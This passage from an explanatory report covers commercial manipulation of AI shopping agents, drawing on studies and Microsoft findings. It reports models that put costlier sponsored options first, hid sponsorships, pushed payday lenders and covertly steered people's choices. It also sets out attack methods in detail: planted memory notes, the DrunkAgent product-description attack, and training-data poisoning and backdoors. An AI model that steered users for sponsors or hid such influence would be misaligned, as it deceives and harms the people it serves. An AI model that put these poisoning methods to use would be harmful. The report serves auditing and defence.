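Most of the prompts that Microsoft quotes ask the assistant to remember a website as an authority, without naming a product to recommend. This could still affect shopping, because an assistant with a note that the blog of F's maker is a reliable source on headphones may give the maker's own ranking more weight than an independent test. Microsoft adds that the assistant might also trust the comments that anyone can post under the blog's articles. The most aggressive prompts put complete advertising copy into memory, including the product's features.

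These companies didn't need technical skill. CiteMET, a free package of code, adds such buttons to a website, and AI Share URL Creator generates the links. Promoters of these tools describe them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure their effects. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the note, or whether any note changed a later recommendation or purchase. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours in Copilot. Because the 50 prompts came from email traffic alone, there were probably more on the web. Microsoft also sells the security software it recommends for finding these links, which is a reason for caution about its warning that a reader's assistant "may already be compromised".

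Microsoft says Copilot now filters known injection patterns and tries to separate the user's instructions from outside content. This separation can only help with these buttons if Copilot detects that someone other than the user wrote the pre-filled request.

### Reviewing and clearing saved memories

A user who suspects a planted note should go through the saved memories in this order:

1. **Open the list.** In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the path is Settings, Chat, Copilot chat, Manage settings, Personalization, Saved memories, and then "Manage saved memories". Microsoft says that most assistants have a setting where users can view what they have stored.
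2. **Copy the entries before changing anything.** A dated screenshot is enough. Once the user deletes a note, she may have no other proof that it existed.
3. **Look for companies, websites and products she doesn't remember mentioning.** Phrases such as "trusted source", "authoritative" or "in future conversations" are especially suspicious, because few people talk about shops that way.
4. **Delete the suspicious notes and repeat the shopping request in a new conversation.** One changed answer proves little, since agents often vary from run to run.
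5. **Clear the whole memory or switch it off if doubts remain.** Copilot's switch is in the same menu. The commuter in the headphone example would then have to mention her glasses every time.

A short note such as "prefers brand F" is harder to judge because the user may really have said it. If the note was planted in the way Microsoft found, her browser history should show a matching visit to the assistant, with a long request in the address. To avoid planted notes, she can hover over a summary button and read the address before clicking.

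Companies can search for these links in their employees' email, Teams messages and click records. Microsoft has published searches for assistant links that contain words like "remember", "trusted" or "cite". A match shows that someone received or clicked such a link, but not that an assistant saved anything. Innocent requests also contain these words, and a seller who has read the list can avoid them.

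Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant why it recommends a product. The answer may reveal the planted note, but the models that Davidson and colleagues tested often gave reasons that didn't match their rankings, so a sensible explanation doesn't rule out a planted note. Deleting notes may not remove all the information an agent has about the user. Alexa for Shopping, for example, also uses past purchases and browsing.

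### When the product has a memory too

In some experimental recommenders, each product also has its own memory. The memory begins as a description of the product, and a language model revises it as the system learns which users like the product. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attacked three such systems in *Get the Agents Drunk* with a method called DrunkAgent, which changes only the description.

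The altered description contains promotional copy and commands that stop the recommender from updating the product's memory, so the copy stays there unchanged. GPT-4 writes ten versions of the copy, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, scores each version by how probable it makes an answer that puts the product first. The program keeps the best five, recombines pieces of others, has GPT-4 smooth the result, and repeats this up to 20 times.

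Each of about 100 simulated users then got a ranking of ten products, including the target. In the basic system, the target, a music CD, came first for 40% of users after the attack, up from 5%. Across all three systems and three types of product, the rate rose from 1–5% to 13–49%. Adding positive words to the CD's description without interfering with its memory raised the rate only to 6%. Having another model paraphrase the descriptions did not stop DrunkAgent, and sometimes made the attack stronger for office products.

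The recommenders ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is very old, and newer models are good at ignoring planted commands. A person who read the whole description would see the commands, although Yang and colleagues call the attack hard to notice because the text has low perplexity.

DrunkAgent would leave no trace in a user's saved notes, because it alters the product's memory, which the operator stores. If a shopping agent works this way, correcting the public listing might not be enough, since the product's memory could still contain the old text, and only the operator could check.

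### Brand preferences that nobody planted

Models also have brand preferences from training, and most of these can be explained without a dishonest seller. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service. When he asked them to name a running shoe brand, the most common answer was Nike. When he asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, it was Brooks. The most common answer changed in this way in 26 of the 42 categories, for example from Chrome to Firefox and from Delta to Singapore Airlines. Individual models picked the same brand they had named only 31% of the time.

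Models from every major developer made similar switches, so if several agents recommend the same niche brand, an auditor can't treat their agreement as a sign of poisoning.

To find out where these preferences come from, Parikh used three open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to imitate example answers. Next, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better answer in each pair.

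Pretraining had already linked certain brands with advice. When Parikh gave one model the beginning of a sentence recommending a good web browser, it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly left the choice between the recommended brand and the better-known one unchanged. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then raised the probability of the recommended brand over the better-known one by 24, 16 and 11 percentage points in the three models.

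The data for this last stage contained almost no brands. In 260,000 pairs of answers, the better answer named the recommended brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the preferences came from the AI models that judged the answers. In the one case he could test, DPO moved the choice 8 points towards the favourites of GPT-4o, the judge, with a wide uncertainty range of 2 to 14 points. So a developer could search the preference data for a brand's name, find almost nothing, and still end up with a model that favours the brand.

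These preferences can matter even when an agent can search the web. Claude Opus 5.5 could have searched for any of the 42 questions but never did. However, the questions were very short and included no budget or other needs. All three open models also came from one laboratory, so other developers' models may acquire their preferences differently.

### How a seller's text could get into training data

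A seller who wants to plant such a preference first has to get text into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do this.

The first attack exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses, where each developer downloads the content later. Some of the domains have expired since the list was compiled, so anyone can buy them and put new content at the old addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a large dataset of captioned images. They couldn't have changed the captions, because those were part of the list.

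The second targets sites such as Wikipedia, whose volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia copies its articles in a predictable order to make the official copies that developers use for training. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before it is copied, and the false text stays in the copy after a volunteer has corrected the live page. Carlini and colleagues warned Wikipedia and the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied. The maintainers of six datasets then adopted the check they recommended for changed content.

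Comment sections offer a simpler route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a comment is to end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled web pages, then put test comments into saved copies of the pages and ran them through the tools that developers use to extract and filter text:

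$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{extraction keeps them}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{filters keep the page}} \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages chosen at random, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comments. These estimates depend on one filtering system, and commercial developers may use stricter ones. Some sites also block automated comments in ways that the saved copies don't show.

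Graf and colleagues found that the text extracted from a page normally leaves out the content of automated ads, so a seller can't buy a place in the training data through display adverts.

### What the planted text does

The best-known result on poisoning comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They tested a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

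With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents weren't enough. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

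Two other studies planted preferences for a product or company, with no trigger. The first is *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that altered the watch photographs. For each of 50 pairs of competitors, such as HP and Epson, they added invented conversations in which a user asks which is better and the assistant always favours the same one. These conversations made up 0.1% of the training text. After SFT and DPO, models with up to 7 billion parameters still favoured the planted brands on questions they hadn't seen.

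Graf and colleagues planted similar comparisons between Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the rate rose from 52.5% without poison to 71.5% at the highest dose. After supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, almost all of the gain disappeared.

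| Study | Planted behaviour | Share of training text | Effect before later training | Effect after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.00016% (13-billion-parameter model) | Worked at every size | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% | Not measured separately | Persisted |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preference for one of two products | 0.1% | Seen in sample answers | Persisted |
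| Graf and colleagues | Preference for one of two companies | 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for one of two companies | 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

The rows for Graf and colleagues refer to their largest model. About 40% of the effect survived SFT in their smallest, 65-million-parameter model, compared with under 15% in the two largest. This suggests that a commercial model, which is far larger and goes through more training afterwards, would lose most of a planted preference. But Zhang and colleagues found that preferences persisted in even larger models. The two studies used different training data and different numbers of brands, and neither tested which difference mattered.

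The most effective poison was also easy to recognise, because it was written as a conversation with the user and assistant labelled. Without the labels, it looked more like a normal comment and worked just as well at first, but after SFT it had no effect on the largest model (−0.3 points).

### Why 250 documents won't buy a brand preference

The study by Souly and colleagues doesn't show that marketers can make a model recommend their brand with just 250 blog posts.

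A trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, so the model learns about it only from the poisoned documents. But a brand like Renault appears in a huge number of honest pages, and a planted preference has to outweigh them. It also has to work for any relevant question, however the shopper words it. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors and say it is still unknown whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

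Later training also affects backdoors and brand preferences differently. It normally doesn't include the secret phrase, so it gives the model no examples that contradict the backdoor. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, more clean training weakened a backdoor, but slowly. Brand preferences seem to change much more easily. In Parikh's open models, DPO on data that didn't mention the brands moved preferences by 11 to 24 points, about as much as Graf and colleagues' highest dose of poison did.

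The reason usually given for the difference is that a general preference needs a fixed share of the training data. The numbers from Graf and colleagues don't support that explanation very well. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, which makes it possible to compare models that received similar amounts of poison:

| Model | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Shift before SFT |
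|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 0.26 million | +9.5 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 0.28 million | +11.1 points |

The larger model trained on about eleven times as much text, but the same amount of poisoned text shifted both models' preferences about equally. The comparison is rough because it covers only three pairs of companies, but it suggests that size doesn't protect a model from planted preferences during pretraining, and that protection comes mainly from what happens afterwards.

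The amounts of text are also fairly similar. The 250 documents that produced a complete backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, about 520,000 tokens moved a preference by 11 points before SFT and 2 points after it. A seller would therefore get a much weaker and less durable effect from a similar amount of text, and would need far more separate posts, because Souly and colleagues' documents were long and the comments averaged fewer than 40 words. At that length, 520,000 tokens is about 10,000 comments in the final data, and the seller would have to post many more than that because the filters remove most of them.

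Planted preferences are weak, but they're harder to filter out than backdoors. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, which removes gibberish and repeated commands. When Graf and colleagues tested this, about two thirds of the planted claims survived, because a claim that Citroën is more comfortable than Renault looks like any other opinion.

A seller also gains less from a preference in the model's weights if the agent reads current pages before it answers. Parikh cites an audit in which search results affected small brands more than the model's prior knowledge did. For most sellers, a page planted for live search is probably the better investment, and it may also end up in the next model's training data.

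None of these studies documents a seller who poisoned training data to promote a product. The researchers planted all the poison themselves, and in 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Microsoft, however, found that 31 companies had tried to poison assistants' memory. So when an agent keeps favouring a brand for one user, a false note in its memory is a more likely explanation than poisoned training data.

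### Poisoned fine-tuning and backdoors in agents

Poison is more powerful in fine-tuning data because there is less of that data and it shapes the answers directly. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and for the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They also cite an earlier study by Wan and colleagues, in which as few as 100 poisoned examples made an older model treat chosen phrases as negative. A marketer could presumably choose a rival's brand name.

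An ordinary seller usually can't access this data. Souly and colleagues say a seller could possibly reach it through outside contractors who write training examples, but that researchers know less about how practical this is. A shop that builds its agent on a modified open model from an unknown source takes a similar risk.

A backdoored agent may also give the user a normal answer. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors in open models that change an agent's tool calls, the commands it uses to search or act. An ordinary detail in the text the agent receives at the start triggers the backdoor, and the answer looks the same with or without that detail. An auditor who compares only the final recommendations would miss this, so the audit also has to record the agent's searches and other actions. Here too, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked. When they outnumbered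 the clean ones, the agent misbehaved even without the trigger.

### Detecting a backdoor

Random testing is unlikely to set off a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoned models usually behaved normally even when given a phrase that resembled the trigger. Detection therefore relies mostly on examining the model's internals.

One technique is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave badly when, for example, the text gives the year as 2024. The probe detected when a model was about to misbehave, although the examples used to train the probe contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM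 Agent Systems* (2026) puts the probe's AUROC above 0.99. However, researchers built these sleeper agents for study, and a backdoor planted to sell headphones might produce quite different activations.

Other methods try to find the trigger itself. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, though, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of them on average would still pass all 13 about one time in 18 ($0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$). The backdoors in the 41 poisoned models were also easier to find because they always produce the same output. A backdoor that recommends brand F in many wordings would be closer to the scanner's harder test, in which six models wrote insecure code. The scanner recovered a working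 trigger in most of those six models, but not all.

An auditor may also learn something useful without finding the exact trigger. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for prompts close in meaning to the trigger. For a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", it listed phrases about deployment first, though none of them set off the backdoor. For a shopping agent, a list full of phrases about one brand or one type of customer would show the auditor where to test.

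Even when a developer finds a backdoor, ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from specialised training that needs no knowledge of the trigger, but concludes that no method can yet certify a model as free of backdoors.

These tools have two major limitations for shoppers. They need access to the model's weights or activations, which the operator of a closed agent rarely gives to outsiders. Most of them also look for a difference between normal and triggered behaviour, and a constant, general preference for brand F produces no such difference.

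An outsider has to work by elimination. The shopper can repeat her request in a new conversation with memory switched off, and then with web search off too, if the agent allows it. If brand F wins only when memory is on, a saved note is the likely cause. If it still wins with both off, the preference comes from the model or from the operator's standing instructions, and she can't determine which from these tests.

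## Check who pays the agent's operator

The operator can influence every stage of a recommendation, because it writes the agent's standing instructions, chooses its tools and decides how the model's output becomes an answer. A marketer who can't get headphones F recommended by editing the listing or planting a page may be able to pay the operator instead. Such payments are often legitimate, but they give the operator a reason to favor F that is unrelated to the shopper's needs.

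| What the seller's money buys | Status in late 2026 | What the shopper can see |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled advertisement near the answer | In use in ChatGPT | The label |
| A paid item or link in the results of a tool the agent uses | In use, but rare | Whatever the agent passes on |
| A commission for the operator when a product sells | OpenAI charged one in early 2026; Shopify offers another as a preview | A disclosure, if the operator writes one; sometimes the link |
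| Standing instructions that favour a sponsor | Studies only | Usually nothing |
| Questions that suit a sponsor | One simulated test | The questions, but not the reason for them |
| Higher output probabilities for a sponsor | Theory only | Nothing directly |

### Advertisements and checkout fees

OpenAI had begun putting ads in ChatGPT by April 2026, according to *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit which found that ChatGPT shows these ads separately, below the generated text. That layout fits OpenAI's statement that its product results are not ads, but it can't show whether partnerships influence those results.

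Operators can also take a share of each sale. In early 2026, OpenAI charged American merchants on Shopify 4% for sales through Instant Checkout. In *Agentic AI monetising ecommerce conversion* (Constantinescu, 2026), the payments consultant Chris Jones compares this with the 10% to 15% that Amazon, eBay and Etsy typically take for bringing customers to sellers. He argues ChatGPT earns its fee the same way, by delivering a buyer who has already decided. Google charged nothing for sales through AI Mode and Gemini in spring 2026, according to AI Central's *The New Middlemen*.

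These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout in March, so the 4% may not apply to purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Meta's agent could place orders at Shopify stores by September, but nobody had disclosed the terms (Ehsan, 2026, *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites*). Judging a particular recommendation requires the merchant terms that applied when the agent made it.

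A flat percentage fee gives the operator only a weak reason to prefer one product to another. At 4%, the operator would earn $5.16 on product C at $129 and $5.80 on product F at $145. It has a stronger reason to prefer merchants who pay the fee over those who don't.

### Commissions that differ between products

Shopify's new scheme creates a larger difference. Search Engine Journal's *Shopify Now Lets Stores Pay The Company Behind Your AI Shopping Agent* (2026) describes the documentation as it stood on 27 October. Shopify mixes promoted products into the catalogue search results it returns to agents. When a shopper buys one, Shopify pays the company behind the agent 0.3% of the order, and a store can add more commission from its advertising campaign. The agent receives the total commission rate, 1.5% in Shopify's example, along with the product's price, rating and number of reviews.

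Suppose Shopify promotes both pairs of headphones, but only F's store adds the further commission, for a total of 1.5%. The operator would earn about $0.39 on C and $2.18 on F. It gets the extra money only if the shopper buys in Shop, Shopify's own app and website, so links for products with the extra commission lead to shop.com. A shopper can look for that address, although it doesn't show that the commission influenced the agent's choice.

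Shopify hasn't said whether a larger commission moves a product up the results, and each operator decides how its agent uses the commission figure. The article's author hasn't tested whether that figure affects models' choices, but he found that two Claude models relied on another number in product data, the review count. In 84 of 100 runs, they chose a water bottle listed with 447,221 reviews, although the store's own page showed 6,537.

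Shopify asks operators to label promoted products before the buyer acts, and leaves the exact wording to them. The scheme is still an invitation-only preview, and Shopify names no company that has joined. The further commission applies only to campaigns in the United States. Even so, the scheme fits poorly with how Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, described shopping through agents in March. PYMNTS's *Shopify Bets Big on Agentic AI* (2026) reports that he called it "fundamentally merit-based".

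### Paid results in the agent's tools

Sometimes the money goes to the owner of a tool the agent uses, a company the shopper may never have heard of. Many agents call outside tools, such as a product search, through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The tool's owner can put paid items in its results, and whether the agent's answer mentions that they are paid then depends on the model.

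Pouryousef and colleagues searched for such ads in November 2026. Of 101,363 MCP servers that anyone could query, 579 (0.57%) showed signs of advertising, and 226 of those returned ads during the test. They also found 173 advertising networks that target agents, but only ten servers referred to any of them. When the researchers could identify who had inserted an ad, it was usually the tool's owner. Most of these owners' ads were affiliate links, which earn the owner a commission on a purchase. Such a link may not steer anyone, because the tool might have returned the same result without it. Sponsored items can change which products the agent receives and in what order, but the researchers traced only 197 such ads, on nine servers, to the tools' owners.

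Only 9.3% of 6,499 ads carried an explicit "sponsored" label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the tool owner's site. EasyList, a blocklist that many web ad blockers use, matched just 4.5% of the links.

Many tools also returned different ads when the researchers kept the subject of a request the same but changed its purpose, for instance by asking to buy something online. An auditor who asks only general questions may therefore miss the ads that real buyers' agents receive.

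The count leaves out servers that require a login and any private tools that a large assistant uses for its own shopping features, so the low rate is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Alexa for Shopping.

### Standing instructions that favour a sponsor

An operator can favour a partner without an advertising network by adding one sentence to the agent's standing instructions. Wu and colleagues tested this with 23 models from seven families. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a company that earns commission from certain airlines. The instructions suggested giving those airlines priority but didn't require it. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had two flights to choose from, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much.

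Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. The researchers recorded whether the model brought up a sponsored alternative and, if so, whether it disclosed the sponsorship.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored flight unasked | Then didn't disclose the sponsorship |
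|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% |

The ranges cover richer and poorer users, and runs with and without step-by-step reasoning. The paper's text gives Claude lower rates for the middle column (28% and 50%) than its results table, the source of the figures here.

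Across all models, 65% of the answers that introduced a sponsored flight didn't disclose the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of these five to recommend the more expensive flight, but also the least likely to disclose the sponsorship when it brought up a sponsored flight. An auditor therefore can't use a model's recommendations to predict whether it will disclose sponsorship, or the reverse. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so checking the facts in an answer would not have revealed the sponsorship.

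Wu and colleagues also varied the commission between 1% and 20% and told the model how much money the user had. They described its choices with a logistic model:

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_{\text{other}} - c_{\text{sp}}}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_{\text{sp}}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The two prices are $c_{\text{sp}}$ and $c_{\text{other}}$, $w$ is the user's wealth, and $r$ is the commission rate. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, $\beta$ the weight it gives to the user's money, and $\gamma$ the weight it gives to the company's commission. Most models responded to the user's money, but the effect of the commission was less consistent. If that also holds for agents using Shopify's catalogue, an instruction to favour partners would be more worrying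 than the commission figure. However, many models already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could do little to increase the rate.

Instructions meant to protect the user don't always work. When the standing instructions told the models to consider only the customer's interests, most recommended the sponsor less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. An operator could therefore show an auditor a fair instruction and still run an agent that favours sponsors. *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, adds that such internal rules can stop working unnoticed when the model changes. Checking whether more users book, the usual commercial test, won't reveal the problem either, because a booking counts the same whether the trip suits the traveller or only pays a higher commission.

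In the most serious result, a user in financial trouble asked for advice. The instructions told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, only where this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the lender, but the other nine models in that test did at least 60% of the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the study with ten open models and the two original models still available, and the study's main claims held up. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the payday lender in all 200 trials. But sponsored flight recommendations nearly disappeared when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table.

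Newer models have replaced those in the original study. The flights differed mainly in price, while real products differ in many ways. The researchers also wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, so the study shows what an operator could achieve with a mild suggestion, but not that any travel site or assistant uses one.

### What a persuasive assistant does to people's choices

The flight study measured recommendations, which people are free to reject. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people reject them. The three Princeton researchers asked 2,012 Americans who read ebooks to choose a Kindle book to receive after the study. They randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest.

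One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In one of these groups, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to pick a sponsored book.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
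|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Someone choosing a book at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

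The chat format alone made little difference, since the gap between the first two rows is not statistically significant. The instruction to persuade made a large difference, and results did not differ significantly across the five models.

The warning and labels together lowered the share by 5.7 points, which was not significant either. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels may help somewhat. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled condition about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, so the comparison is a little less reliable. Even with both the warning and the labels, more than half of the people chose a sponsored book. In ACES, by contrast, a "Sponsored" tag made shopping agents less likely to pick a product.

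Only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported any bias, but those who did were 80.1% accurate in identifying which books it had promoted.

In the transcripts, the chatbots rarely made false claims, but they wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. They were also much more likely to attach warnings to its rivals or give them flat, perfunctory descriptions. Both tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise did, although the researchers didn't vary the tactics at random, so the tactics may not have caused those choices. If an agent writes a paragraph about F and one lukewarm line about C, the imbalance is worth following up. These signs were weaker when a chatbot hid its intent, because it described rivals almost as fully as the sponsored book and the difference in length fell to 29 words.

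Participants could also exchange their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions, so the persuaded readers seemed to value their choice about as much as the others did. Once they learned which books had sponsors, about 5 percentage points fewer kept theirs.

This result may be due more to the catalogue than to persuasion in general. The chatbot's search tool returned the five books closest to each request and marked one as sponsored, so the sponsored book was usually a reasonable match. The books all cost $10 or less, and the participants weren't spending their own money. A sponsored flight at twice the price would be much worse for the buyer.

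### Steering by the choice of question

An operator can favour sponsors by choosing what the agent asks the shopper, even if it keeps sponsors out of the recommendation step. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) describes a small test of this with two products and a simulated user.

In one of Li's examples, headphone pair A costs $103 and pair B costs $114. B is much more comfortable, A is much better on another feature, and their batteries are equally good. The agent asks whether wearing comfort or battery life matters more. Two shoppers truthfully answer "wearing comfort", and the recommender picks B for both.

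| | Weight on A's strong feature | Weight on comfort | Weight on battery | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shopper | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| Second shopper | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.530 | 0.801 |

B suits the second shopper but not the first, whose most important feature never came up. Someone who sees only the question, the answer and the recommendation can't tell the two cases apart.

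In the main test, one model asked a question and a separate recommender, which had no information about who the sponsor was, chose a product. Across 40 cases with neutral questions, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40% of the time. The rate stayed at 40% when the questioner's instructions only mentioned that the platform would profit. It rose to 70% when the instructions were to ask about the sponsored product's best feature and leave out its rival's. Those instructions made the result worse for the simulated user in 12 cases and better in none.

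An AI judge reviewed 20 of the answers that followed these slanted questions and rated every recommendation consistent with what the user had said. All 20 failed a separate check of whether the questions had covered the relevant trade-off. An investigator should therefore list the features on which the candidates differ most and check which ones the agent never asked about. In Li's test, one extra neutral question in the uncertain cases removed almost all the harm.

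The evidence is thin. Li invented the shoppers and their preferences, every case used the same two-product pattern, and only an explicit order to slant the questions had any effect. Nothing here shows that an existing shopping agent slants its questions.

### Changing the model's output probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. An operator that runs its own model can change those numbers just before the pick. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, calls the commercial version Probability Placement and writes the change as

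$$P'(w) \propto P(w)\, e^{\lambda s(w)}$$

where $s(w)$ scores how well the token $w$ suits the sponsor and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose the model would name F's brand with a probability of 20% at the point where it makes its recommendation, and the adjustment multiplies that brand's weight by three. The new probability is $0.6/(0.8+0.6)$, or about 43%. C can still win, so the answers continue to vary in a natural way.

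The method is technically realistic because some providers already alter token probabilities to watermark text. It also does not appear in the agent's instructions, so leaked instructions would not reveal a sponsor. Camargo gives no evidence that any assistant uses it for advertising.

Outside tests can still detect the resulting preference, for example if the agent keeps choosing F however the tester words the request, but they can't identify its cause. Camargo proves that an adjustment of this kind can make another model exactly match any set of output probabilities a biased model could produce, as long as that other model could already produce each of those outputs. Telling a biased model from an adjusted one requires internal records, access to the system or a comparison with the unadjusted model.

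### When the shop and its sellers both profit

Some operators, such as Amazon, also run the shop whose listings the agent ranks. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates such a platform and its sellers, each learning by trial and error what earns them the most. Six sellers choose how heavily to optimise their descriptions and how much to pay for a better position. The platform decides how much those payments count in the ranking. The agent is a formula with biases modelled on those of real agents.

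The simulation measures consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. The baseline is a market in which the platform ranks by quality and nobody manipulates descriptions. When only the platform learned, consumer surplus fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because better sellers had higher margins and could afford more optimisation. When both learned, it fell by 37.1%, more than double the 17.4% fall from adding the two separate effects. Paid ranking put weaker products in the positions the agent favours, and optimised descriptions then made them more likely to sell.

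Sellers' optimisation did not harm shoppers as long as payments made up no more than two thirds of the ranking. When payments decided the ranking completely, the optimisation cut consumer surplus by 69.2%. The paper describes a sudden switch from harmless to harmful, but its simulation included no values between two thirds and 100%, so the harm could begin anywhere in that range. The benefit from sellers' optimisation also depends on the assumption that good products have higher margins. A modest practical lesson is that if a heavily optimised listing keeps winning, the investigator should find out whether the shop also sells positions in its ranking.

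### The case for sponsorship

Operators have a serious argument for taking sellers' money. Running large models is expensive, and advertising can fund access for people who couldn't afford a subscription. A labelled offer tells shoppers who paid for it, and it may introduce them to a product they would have missed. A commission costs the seller nothing unless somebody buys. Ads need not make the assistant much worse, either. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructions to serve ads lowered an older chatbot's performance on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. Many shoppers also like the results. City News Service's *AI Shopping Assistants That May Have Their Own Agendas* reports Adobe figures in which 72% of people who used AI assistants said they were less likely to return what they bought, though the same shoppers spent more.

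Operators also have to keep their users' trust. Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett (2026) describe the trade-off in *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*. A shop earns an extra commission $c$ by listing the more expensive headphones first, but loses $L$ if a shopper who wanted the cheaper pair is dissatisfied. If $c < L$, the shop does better by respecting her request.

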